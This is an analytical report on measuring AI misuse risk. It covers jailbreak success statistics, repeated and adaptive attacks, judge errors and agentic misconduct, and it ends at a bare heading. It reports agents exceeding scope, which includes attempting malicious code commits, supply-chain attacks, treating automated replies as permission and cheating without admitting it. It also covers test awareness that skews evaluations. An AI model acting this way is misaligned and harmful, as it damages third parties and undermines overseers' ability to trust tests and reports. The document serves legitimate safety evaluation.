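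Fable 5's advantage comes partly from empty replies. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of the pooled attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that the models answered, the attack success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, so an adversarial claim should use the success rate over all attempts. The rate among answered attempts helps explain where the protection comes from.

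Franco also tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models and with a newer attacking model, so part of the rise from Fable 5 may be due to the change of attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should do better with every kind of attack, whereas persuasion improved far more than tree search did. The argument is plausible, but Franco supports it by saying that the tree-search gap vanishes among answered attempts, and the study's own figures of 9.7% and 12.1% contradict this. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

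The goals range from ransomware to insults and copyright infringement, and the models fail on different ones. Fable 5.1's rate reaches 45.6% on psychological manipulation but is zero on phishing and ransomware, where Opus 4.8's is 26.7%. None of the 55 subcategories is devoted to biological or chemical weapons, so the overall rates are weak evidence about thresholds for catastrophic harm, even leaving aside how severe each jailbreak was. The test also left out the filters and monitoring that a provider might add in production, which would lower the rates.

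Franco warns that at millions of interactions a day, an 8.19% success rate means a steady stream of harmful outputs. This mixes the average-case and adversarial readings, because the 8.19% is a share of the harmful goals that an automated attacker pursued, not of ordinary interactions.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays prompts written without regard to the particular defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence or learns from its refusals, then changes approach. Against Opus 4.8, Franco's fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts and tree search in 8.52%, a fiftyfold gap. Part of that gap arises because Franco tried six templates on each goal and counted each try separately. An attacker who used all six could have succeeded on up to 1.0% of the goals, so tree search succeeded on at least eight times as many.

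A developer that knows the fixed prompts can train its model to refuse them, and a low score then mostly shows that the model resists those prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences and found that adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own evaluations.

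Fixed tests are still useful because they are cheap to run, repeatable, and quick to reveal whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Adaptive tests are harder to compare because each model faces different prompts. Testers can still use the same procedure for each model and give the attacker the same budget, including any time spent studying the defence.

However, an attack can be strong without feedback. Franco's persuasion attack received none, yet its success rate against Fable 5.1 was within about a percentage point of tree search's. A developer that tested only with fixed templates would have missed both attacks.

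### What a failed attack shows

One harmful reply proves that the model can produce it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and it needs neither a rate nor a representative sample. A failed attack proves much less. If $T$ is the set of attackers that the testers imitated and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attackers with the same budget, then

$$\max_{A \in T} R_{\text{adv}}(A, b) \;\le\; \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}} R_{\text{adv}}(A, b)$$

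The right-hand side is the highest success rate any attacker in $\mathcal{A}$ could achieve or approach. Adding attackers to $T$ can raise the left-hand side but never lower it, so the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

Grading errors can also make the measured rate higher or lower than the true one. Franco's panel saw only the replies that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but could not find harmful replies that the scorer had missed.

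The time experts take to succeed, by contrast, is an upper bound on the least time any team would need. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed seven hours, but a better or luckier team might have needed one hour. A team that gives up after 40 hours shows only that it would have needed longer.

Failing to find a weakness is more reassuring when the test was more likely to find one if it existed. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a universal jailbreak that experts could find. If a week of testing has an 80% chance of finding such a jailbreak if it exists, a week without success lowers the assessor's probability to about 17%. If the test has only a 10% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to about 47%.

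The institute had broken every system it had tested, so a starting estimate of 50% may be too low. An assessor who started at 95% would still be at about 79% after the better of these two tests failed to break the system.

Testers can roughly estimate a test's power by having the same team, with the same budget, attack a system with known weaknesses. If the team fails there too, its failure on the new system is very little evidence that the system is secure. If it succeeds, its failure on the new system is stronger evidence, but only about the kinds of attack the team knows how to make.

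A developer can also test what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards completely. Its testers would take a version of the model without refusal training or filters and try to bring out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. If experts still can't get dangerous help from that version, a jailbreak of the released model probably won't provide it either. The same problem remains in a weaker form, because the testers may have missed something that a more skilled person would have drawn out.

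## How repeated attempts turn a low rate into a likely success

In the invented chat service, the model answered 0.2% of plain harmful requests, yet 60% of persistent attackers succeeded. Those attackers also tried jailbreaks, but repetition alone can produce a difference that large. Because a model's replies vary, resending a refused request gives the attacker another chance of an answer, so the probability of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

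### The formula for k attempts

Suppose each attempt at one harmful goal succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. In every other case the attacker has succeeded at least once:

$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that an attack can look far more effective without any change in how often a single attempt works. An attacker would need about 460 attempts to reach 60% at the invented service's rate of 0.2%.

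If an attacker makes $k$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly $kp$ while $kp$ is well below 1. At a 1% success rate, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance. The chance then grows more slowly, because a later attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300.

By the rule of three, an attacker who makes about $3/p$ attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Whoever makes more attempts is therefore more likely to find a failure. If a request's true failure rate $p$ is 0.1%, a developer who tries it 300 times will see no failure about three times in four, while an attacker who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

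### Three sets of requests with the same average

The formula applies to one request with one value of $p$. Testers usually publish an average over many requests, and that average alone does not determine the chance of success after $k$ attempts.

Suppose three large sets of harmful requests each have an average $p$ of 1%. In the first set, every request has a $p$ of exactly 1%. In the second, $p$ follows a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1 using two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and has a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\beta$ = 9.9, the mean is 1%, but half the requests have a $p$ below about 1 in 16,000, while roughly 18% have a $p$ above 1%. In the third set, 1% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do.

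| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50.2% | 1% |

Each entry is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once. A test with one attempt per request would give about 1% for all three sets, so it would not reveal the difference between them.

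The first and third sets are the two extremes. For any set with mean $\bar p$, if attempts on the same request are independent,

$$\bar p \;\le\; \text{success within } k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k \;\le\; k\bar p$$

Unevenness lowers the result because some attempts are wasted. An attacker gains nothing by breaking an easy request again, and more attempts on a hard request add little chance of success. Repeated failure also suggests that a request is hard. In the Beta example, the first attempt on a randomly chosen request has a 1% chance of success, but after 100 failures the next attempt has only a $0.1/110$, or 0.09%, chance because the request is probably one of the hard ones.

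Real defences can differ in the same way. On one open model, *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured one defence that stopped 99.77% of single attempts and another that stopped 95.56%. Over 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, attackers achieved 12 goals against the first defence and 10 against the second. If every goal had been equally vulnerable, they would have achieved about 21 and 99. A developer who compared only the single-attempt rates would have expected the first defence to protect much better, but the two performed about equally against persistent attackers.

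The average does determine the result if the attacker picks a new request at random each time and is satisfied with any success. Each attempt then has an independent 1% chance of success, so in all three sets the attacker has a 63.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This matters for ordinary traffic, where conversations are more like independent random requests than repeated attempts at one goal.

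### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. In Best-of-N sampling, an attacker makes N separate attempts at a goal and needs only one to work. They assume that each request has its own fixed probability $p$ of success per attempt, that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution across requests, and that attempts on the same request are independent.

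A request with probability $p$ survives $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR}(k) = 1-\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here $B$ is the Beta function, the constant that makes the distribution's probabilities add up to 1. For large $k$, the surviving share is close to a power law:

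$$1-\text{ASR}(k) \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how quickly the surviving share shrinks. If $\alpha$ is 1, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share to a tenth of its previous value. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the share falls only to 79% of its previous value. When $\alpha$ is small, many requests have a $p$ very close to zero, so the attacker makes slow progress. One passage in the paper states this relation backwards, but the formula is clear.

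To test the method, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their best version measures the success rate at the small budget $n$ and uses the fitted $\alpha$ only to extend the curve:

$$1-\text{ASR}(k) \approx \big(1-\text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

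Its average error across the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that puts each request's observed success rate into the k-attempt formula. The simpler method fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a $p$ of 0.2% would show no success in 100 attempts about 82% of the time, yet an attacker with 1,000 attempts would break it about 86% of the time.

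The worst prediction was 82.5% where the true figure was 88.6%, and the remaining errors tended to be underestimates. Underestimates make a system look safer than it is, so a developer who relied on the method should leave a margin for error.

The experiments also show that ranking attacks by their average single-attempt success rate can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for one attack and 15% for another. The second attack overtook the first by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the first. The first attack worked very well on some requests and hardly at all on others, while the second attack's success rate varied less from request to request.

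### Whether the power law lasts

Assuming a Beta distribution is convenient, but the assumption doesn't always hold. When Feng and colleagues checked the fit, it passed in nine of the 12 combinations. They attribute the other three to borderline test results or to too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

The Beta model also gives every request a $p$ above zero, which implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on all of them. This is false if a filter blocks some request every time. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share $\pi$ of unbreakable requests, which caps the success rate at $1-\pi$. But no finite test can distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a billion attempts.

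Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes that $p$ roughly follows a log-normal distribution across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This gives fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. The surviving share still falls as the number of attempts $k$ increases, but the exponent rises slowly with $k$ instead of staying fixed.

Biroli fitted the log-normal and Beta models to data from up to 100 attempts on two small open Qwen models, then compared their predictions with results from up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal model's predictions of the surviving share were off by a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models (0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The Beta model's predictions were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 (0.22 and 0.29 on the same scale). For one Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so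 the choice between them matters mainly when there are many attempts.

Feng and colleagues' data give some support to a changing exponent. They report the success rate of one attack on GPT-4.1-mini at four budgets, which can be compared with the curve implied by their fitted parameters ($\alpha$ = 0.99, $\beta$ = 3.94).

| Attempts per request | Measured success rate | Fitted Beta curve |
|---|---|---|
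| 20 | 83.65% | 83.3% |
| 50 | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| 200 | 98.81% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 99.6% |

The curve fits well throughout when the error is measured in percentage points. But at 1,000 attempts it predicts that 0.4% of requests remain unbroken, while the measured share is 0.03%. The measured share fell with an exponent of about 1.0 between 20 and 50 attempts, about 1.2 between 50 and 200, and about 2.3 between 200 and 1,000, whereas a single power law would have a constant exponent.

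Some of that rise probably comes from the size of the test set. With 159 requests, a surviving share of 1.19% is about two requests, so the end of the curve depends on the few hardest ones. Biroli shows that once only the hardest request in a finite set remains, the surviving share falls exponentially whatever the underlying distribution. More attempts can't fix this, so testers who want to know about very resistant requests have to add more requests to the set.

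Biroli's evidence comes from small open models and a single English dataset. Most of the experiments added noise inside the model, which an outside attacker could not do, although a smaller check with altered text gave a similar pattern. Both statistical models also assume repeated attempts of the same kind, so neither would predict that an adaptive attacker can have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

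### Rare failures among billions of ordinary queries

The same arithmetic applies to a service that nobody is deliberately attacking. If queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ have elicitation probabilities $p(x_1), \dots, p(x_n)$, the chance of at least one harmful output is what Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

When each query is a fresh draw from the input distribution, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ queries, averaged over all possible samples, is $1-(1-R_{\text{avg}})^n$, even if the probability of harm varies widely between queries. When malicious users only made plain requests, the invented service gave 2 harmful answers per 100 million conversations. Any one conversation will probably not cause harm, but with ten million conversations a day, the service has an 18% chance of at least one harmful answer on a given day. Over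 30 days, the chance rises to 99.8%, and the expected number of harmful answers is six.

Such a low rate is hard to estimate from a small test. Jones and colleagues convert each test query's elicitation probability, $p$, to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and keep the ten highest scores. In many situations, the highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line and extend it to estimate how high the largest $p$ is likely to be among, say, 90,000 queries.

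Overall, the forecasts of this largest value were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Low forecasts are dangerous because they would falsely reassure a developer.

These forecasts concern the worst query in a day's traffic, which is the easiest one to exploit. The Beta and log-normal curves concern the opposite end of the distribution. After many attempts on a fixed set of goals, the attacker has broken all but the hardest requests, so the success rate depends on those. A statistical model that fits one end well may fit the other badly, so good results for Best-of-N prediction are no reason to trust forecasts about traffic.

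Jones and colleagues also drew their misuse queries from an automated generator of requests for dangerous instructions, not from ordinary customers. A developer could apply the method to sampled traffic, but a sample from a service like the invented one would usually contain no malicious conversations. The ten highest scores would then come from harmless conversations, and the developer could learn nothing from a line through them about a small group of users with much higher probabilities. For misuse, the developer would have to sample or simulate that group separately.

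### False alarms accumulate as well

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. If the errors are independent, the share of goals with at least one false success after $k$ attempts is $1-(1-0.01)^k$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this share reaches about 39.5% after 50 attempts. After 400 attempts it would be 98%, the same as for an attack that works 1% of the time.

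The 1% error rate is assumed, not measured, and real errors may not be independent. A judge that misreads one kind of answer will tend to misread it every time, so the false successes may cluster on a few goals. Even so, an error rate that hardly matters in a single-attempt test can account for most of the recorded successes when there are many attempts.

Missed successes distort the measured success rate much less than false alarms do. If the judge misses one success in five, an attack with a $p$ of 1% appears to have a $p$ of 0.8%. After 400 attempts, the measured success rate is 96% instead of 98%, because an attack that succeeds once usually succeeds again, which gives the judge another chance to detect it. Testers who plan to allow many attempts should choose a judge with very few false alarms, even if it misses some real successes.

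Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts greatly raised the success rate of harmful requests, but the size of the increase depended on how success was judged. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model released in 2023. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their automated judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model with a detailed scoring guide. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

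If that reading is roughly right, the average $p$ was at least 0.54%, the value that would give 42% if all requests were equally vulnerable. At that rate, a test with one answer to each of 50 requests would find no failures about three times in four. The absence of failures in the single-answer test was therefore weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

Judge errors also limit what the forecasts can show. Feng and colleagues checked their forecasts against verdicts from the same judges that supplied the data, so the 1.66-point error measures how well they predicted those verdicts. In Biroli's experiments, a blind human audit found that only 14% of the answers one judge flagged for one model were harmful, compared with 79% for the other judge. A forecast could match the first judge almost perfectly and still greatly exaggerate the harm. The simplest safeguard is to have a person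 confirm at least one successful answer for each goal the test counts as broken.

### When a jailbreak undermines an average

An average-case figure limits how often a particular kind of input can succeed only if that input is common. If a group of inputs $G$ makes up a share $D(G)$ of the traffic, it contributes $D(G)$ times its own failure rate to the total. That contribution cannot exceed $R_{\text{avg}}$, so

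$$\text{failure rate within } G \;\le\; \frac{R_{\text{avg}}}{D(G)}$$

Suppose a developer has correctly shown that $R_{\text{avg}}$ is one in a million. A type of request that makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations can then fail at most 0.1% of the time. One that makes up 1 in 100,000 can fail up to 10% of the time, and one that makes up less than 1 in a million can fail every time. At ten million conversations a day, this last group includes any type of request that users send fewer than ten times a day, as is normally the case for a new jailbreak at first.

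A jailbreak contradicts a claim about the rate of harmful responses in past traffic only if the share of that traffic already using it, multiplied by its success rate, exceeds the claimed rate. In that case, the developer's sample or judge missed some harmful responses.

A claim about future traffic is more fragile, because the jailbreak can change the distribution. If a share $a$ of future conversations uses a jailbreak with success rate $s$, and the rest behave as before, the new average is

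$$R' = (1-a)\,R_{\text{avg}} + a\,s$$

Suppose the invented service, which gives 2 harmful answers per 100 million conversations, had promised to stay below one per million. If a jailbreak works 60% of the time, 17 uses a day among ten million conversations would push the rate above that limit, while 16 would leave it just below.

An average over ordinary traffic cannot show that an attacker will probably fail, because an attacker chooses the input. In the third set of requests above, only 1% of requests ever succeed, but an attacker who knows which ones they are and wants what they provide succeeds on the first attempt. Repetition doesn't help an attacker who wants one of the other 99%, but a universal jailbreak would let many of those requests succeed easily.

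An average over harmful requests is more useful because it describes the right inputs. It becomes informative if its author also limits attempts to $k$ per goal. An attacker who only repeats requests from the measured set will then break, on average, at most a fraction $k\bar p$ of goals. If $\bar p$ is one in a million and $k$ is 100, that is 1 goal in 10,000. The bound does not cover wordings outside the set.

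Attackers who share results can make many more attempts together than any one of them could alone. Suppose 1,000 people each try five different approaches, and each approach independently has a 0.1% chance of being a working jailbreak. Each person has only a 0.5% chance of success, so a developer could truthfully say that a typical attacker will fail. Yet the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 99.3%. If that person publishes the jailbreak, the other 999 can use it on their next attempt. The relevant $k$ is then the total number of attempts by everyone who shares results, and the relevant $p$ for later users is the success rate of the published jailbreak.

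An attacker's chance of success can be well below these figures, partly because vulnerability is uneven, as the three sets showed, and partly because attempts are often correlated. If a filter blocks a particular text every time, sending it 100 times is no more effective than sending it once, and slight rewordings may add little. An attacker who varies the approach can recover some of the lost chances, so a developer should not assume that the correlation measured with one kind of attack will hold for another.

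Detection limits how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would then have only about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, whereas with unlimited attempts they would almost certainly succeed eventually. Detection helps most against attackers who need many easily detected failures, and hardly at all against someone with a published jailbreak that works the first time.

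A jailbreak result disproves an adversarial claim if the attacker named in the claim could find or look up the jailbreak and use it within the stated budget. A success that required training access no customer has, or 10,000 attempts on a service that allows 50, does not disprove a claim about customers. Neither does a false positive from the judge. A jailbreak also has almost no bearing on an average-case claim about accidents, because people who are not trying to get past the safeguards are very unlikely to send it.

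## Harmful behaviour when nobody is attacking the model

A model that works as an agent, carrying out long tasks through software tools, can do harm that nobody asked for. It might delete files without permission, or break into another system because that looked like the quickest way to finish its task. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem from misuse by malicious people, and concluded that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra had to cover both.

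The average-case reading applies to a model's own conduct with little change. It concerns how often the model acts harmfully across the mix of tasks people ordinarily give it, as in OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks. The adversarial reading has no attacker here, so the nearest equivalent to an attack is a hard situation, which can arise without anyone intending it. The model might face a deadline, conflicting goals, broader permissions than its task needs, or a misconfigured environment in which the permitted route doesn't work.

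Suppose a share $q$ of tasks put the model in a hard situation. If it acts harmfully in a share $f_{\text{hard}}$ of those tasks and a share $f_{\text{ord}}$ of the others, then

$$R_{\text{avg}} = q\,f_{\text{hard}} + (1-q)\,f_{\text{ord}}$$

Unlike jailbreaks, hard situations usually arise by chance, so their rarity offers some protection. If one task in a million involves a situation in which a model acts harmfully 30% of the time, a service that handles ten million tasks a day would average three incidents a day.

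One faulty setting can put thousands of agents in the same hard situation at once, and a malicious user can create such a situation on purpose, for instance by inventing an emergency. An agent that keeps looking for ways to finish a blocked task also has many chances to find a harmful one, much as an attacker gains from repeated attempts.

### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* treats the model itself as the threat and assumes that it is trying to finish its task, not to do damage. Each of the 979 scenarios gives the model a job and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and spell out the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so using them has no real effect. Neither takes special skill to use, so the model's choice reflects its propensity more than its capability.

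The safe tool never works. Each time the model calls it correctly, the model gets an error message and an explanation that the fault lies elsewhere in the software. The testers then send up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure. A run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out. The testers repeat every scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. The pressures are urgent deadlines, financial losses, shrinking resources, offers of more authority, threats to shut down or replace the model, and signs that nobody is watching.

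The published results date from November 2025 and describe models that their developers have since replaced. In *Crumbling Under Pressure*, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) report that models chose the harmful tool in an average of 18.6% of cases without pressure and 46.9% with it. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, at 2.2%. Its rate rose to 10.5% under maximum pressure, and to 40.3% when the harmful tool also had an innocuous name. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%.

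Some of the rise under pressure may come from the extra rounds. A model with a constant 2.2% chance of using the harmful tool in each round would reach 10.5% after five rounds, even if pressure had no effect. Real rounds are probably not independent, so this may not be what happened with o3. To separate the two effects, testers could compare these runs with runs in which the messages only repeat the request.

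The evidence for the effect of renaming the tool is stronger, because the number of rounds and the warnings about consequences are the same under either name. Giving the tool an innocuous name raised the rate from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 12.2% to 47.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These models seem to have relied partly on alarming words in the tool's name. Few workplace tools have alarming names, so the results with innocuous names may be the better guide to real use.

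Sehwag and Siegel compare the 46.9% with the near-zero rate they think deployment requires. But the safe tool failed in every scenario, whereas it would usually succeed in ordinary work. The figure therefore estimates $f_{\text{hard}}$ for one kind of hard situation, in which the model must either do harm or leave the task unfinished, and provides no information about $q$.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

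In July 2026, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents based on seven models had to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

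In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
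| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so each model's rate is more useful. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. The number of actions is a poor basis for a rate because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of them in one sustained effort.

The 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), one of Sol's two actions used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Because one agent's misconduct made further misconduct easier, the true uncertainty is wider than that interval.

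AISI's own mistakes made the situation harder. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the exercise. The instructions also didn't explain how agents could use the internet, although OpenAI notes that they did list the networks in scope and name several systems out of scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

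AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. The test conditions differed from normal customer use, chiefly because the classifiers were off. But nobody designed the misconfigured prompts to put pressure on the models. If specialists in testing AI can create such a situation by accident, ordinary companies probably will too.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would behave similarly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a safer set-up in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. The task was again a cybersecurity evaluation, and AISI again had Astra's cyber classifiers switched off to measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

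Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on) in 29.2% of runs, although no one had asked it to and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 had fewer runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, so its zero rate is less reliable.

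When AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, the rate fell substantially, though Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Ambiguous instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Astra often acknowledged the task's scope in its written reasoning before going beyond it.

Astra also often asked for permission, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that counted only requests for permission would have ranked Astra as the most cautious of the three.

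These results reverse the models' ranking on ordinary work. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, 0.063% of Astra's tasks and 0.135% of Sol's received a serious flag. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by Socket, which sells software supply-chain security, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, though the accompanying system card included them. Both sets of results can be correct because they cover different situations.

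Which model is safer overall depends on how often they face hard situations like AISI's scenario. As an illustration, if a serious flag and a completed attack were equally bad, and the models behaved in use as they did in these two tests, Astra would do less harm than Sol as long as fewer than about 1 task in 320 resembled that scenario. If a completed attack were 100 times as bad, the break-even point would fall to about 1 task in 32,000. With the classifiers on, many attacks might fail, which would change both break-even points.

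### Averages over situations that testers chose

AISI's 29.2% and PropensityBench's 46.9% are averages over situations that the testers built, not over ordinary use. Like a red-teaming result, each is only a lower bound on the worst case. Neither strictly bounds the rate in ordinary use, although testers who chose hard situations would normally expect that rate to be lower.

To get closer to the worst case, testers would have to search for it, for example by repeatedly varying the instructions, permissions and pressure and keeping the changes that made the model behave worse, much as an adaptive attacker does. AISI instead started from incidents that had already happened. It acknowledges that a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent and open question.

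A claim about hard situations can be as testable as one about attackers if its author states what the model knows, which tools and permissions it has, whether a permitted way to do the task exists, how long the model may keep trying, and which safeguards are on. The same requirement applies to the MASK honesty test and to the behavioural audit of xAI's Grok 4.20.

Estimating the rate in ordinary use also requires $q$. Developers can learn something about $q$ from their logs by counting how often tools fail, instructions conflict or tasks turn out to be impossible within the agent's permissions. They can do this before any harm occurs, and without having to find malicious users who are trying to hide. The count would still miss kinds of hard situation that developers hadn't thought to look for.

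A model may also break rules in situations not designed to be difficult. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating (pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means) had attempted it at least once. This shows that the behaviour is widespread across the tested models, but not how often any one model does it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so a developer that relied on its agents' own reports would undercount the incidents.

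### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which this happens, $r_1$ the rate of harmful conduct in those runs, and $r_0$ the rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

In real use, a model that never thinks it is being tested would act harmfully at a rate closer to $r_0$. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and acts harmfully in 0.1% of those runs but in 5% of the others. Testers would measure 1.08%, about a fifth of the 5% that matters to users. More of the same tests would make the measurement more precise but no closer to 5%.

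Even if testers know nothing about $r_1$, they know that $r_0$ cannot exceed $m/(1-a)$. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time. If its reasoning revealed every case, the rate of serious flags, 0.063% overall, could be at most 0.070% in the runs where Astra did not recognise the test. But if Astra had recognised 90% of the runs as tests, mostly without showing it, the limit would be 0.63%, ten times the measured rate. Applying either limit to real use also assumes that Astra recognises risky tasks as tests about as often as harmless ones.

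The correction is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of $a$. Testers can estimate it from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but newer models have more control over what they write. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI asked models to alter reasoning of moderate length in specified ways, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. At the highest reasoning settings, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks included no written reasoning at all. The absence of any mention of a test in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

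OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the newer model's system card, thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so, and that test results will become more misleading over time. OpenAI reports that the two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. If the newer model recognises more tests and behaves better when it does, it could behave worse than GPT-6 Astra in actual use despite similar scores.

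Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes nothing around it is real may attempt things it would avoid on a live system. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result, which could have raised or lowered the 29.2% figure. AISI is also unsure how far the agents in its July tests believed they were in a fictional exercise.

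Harmful conduct matters even when a model believes it is in a test, because the model may be wrong and do real harm. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, told agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The name of one invented target happened to match a real website. OpenAI reports that a model broke into that site, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

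### The release that OpenAI cancelled

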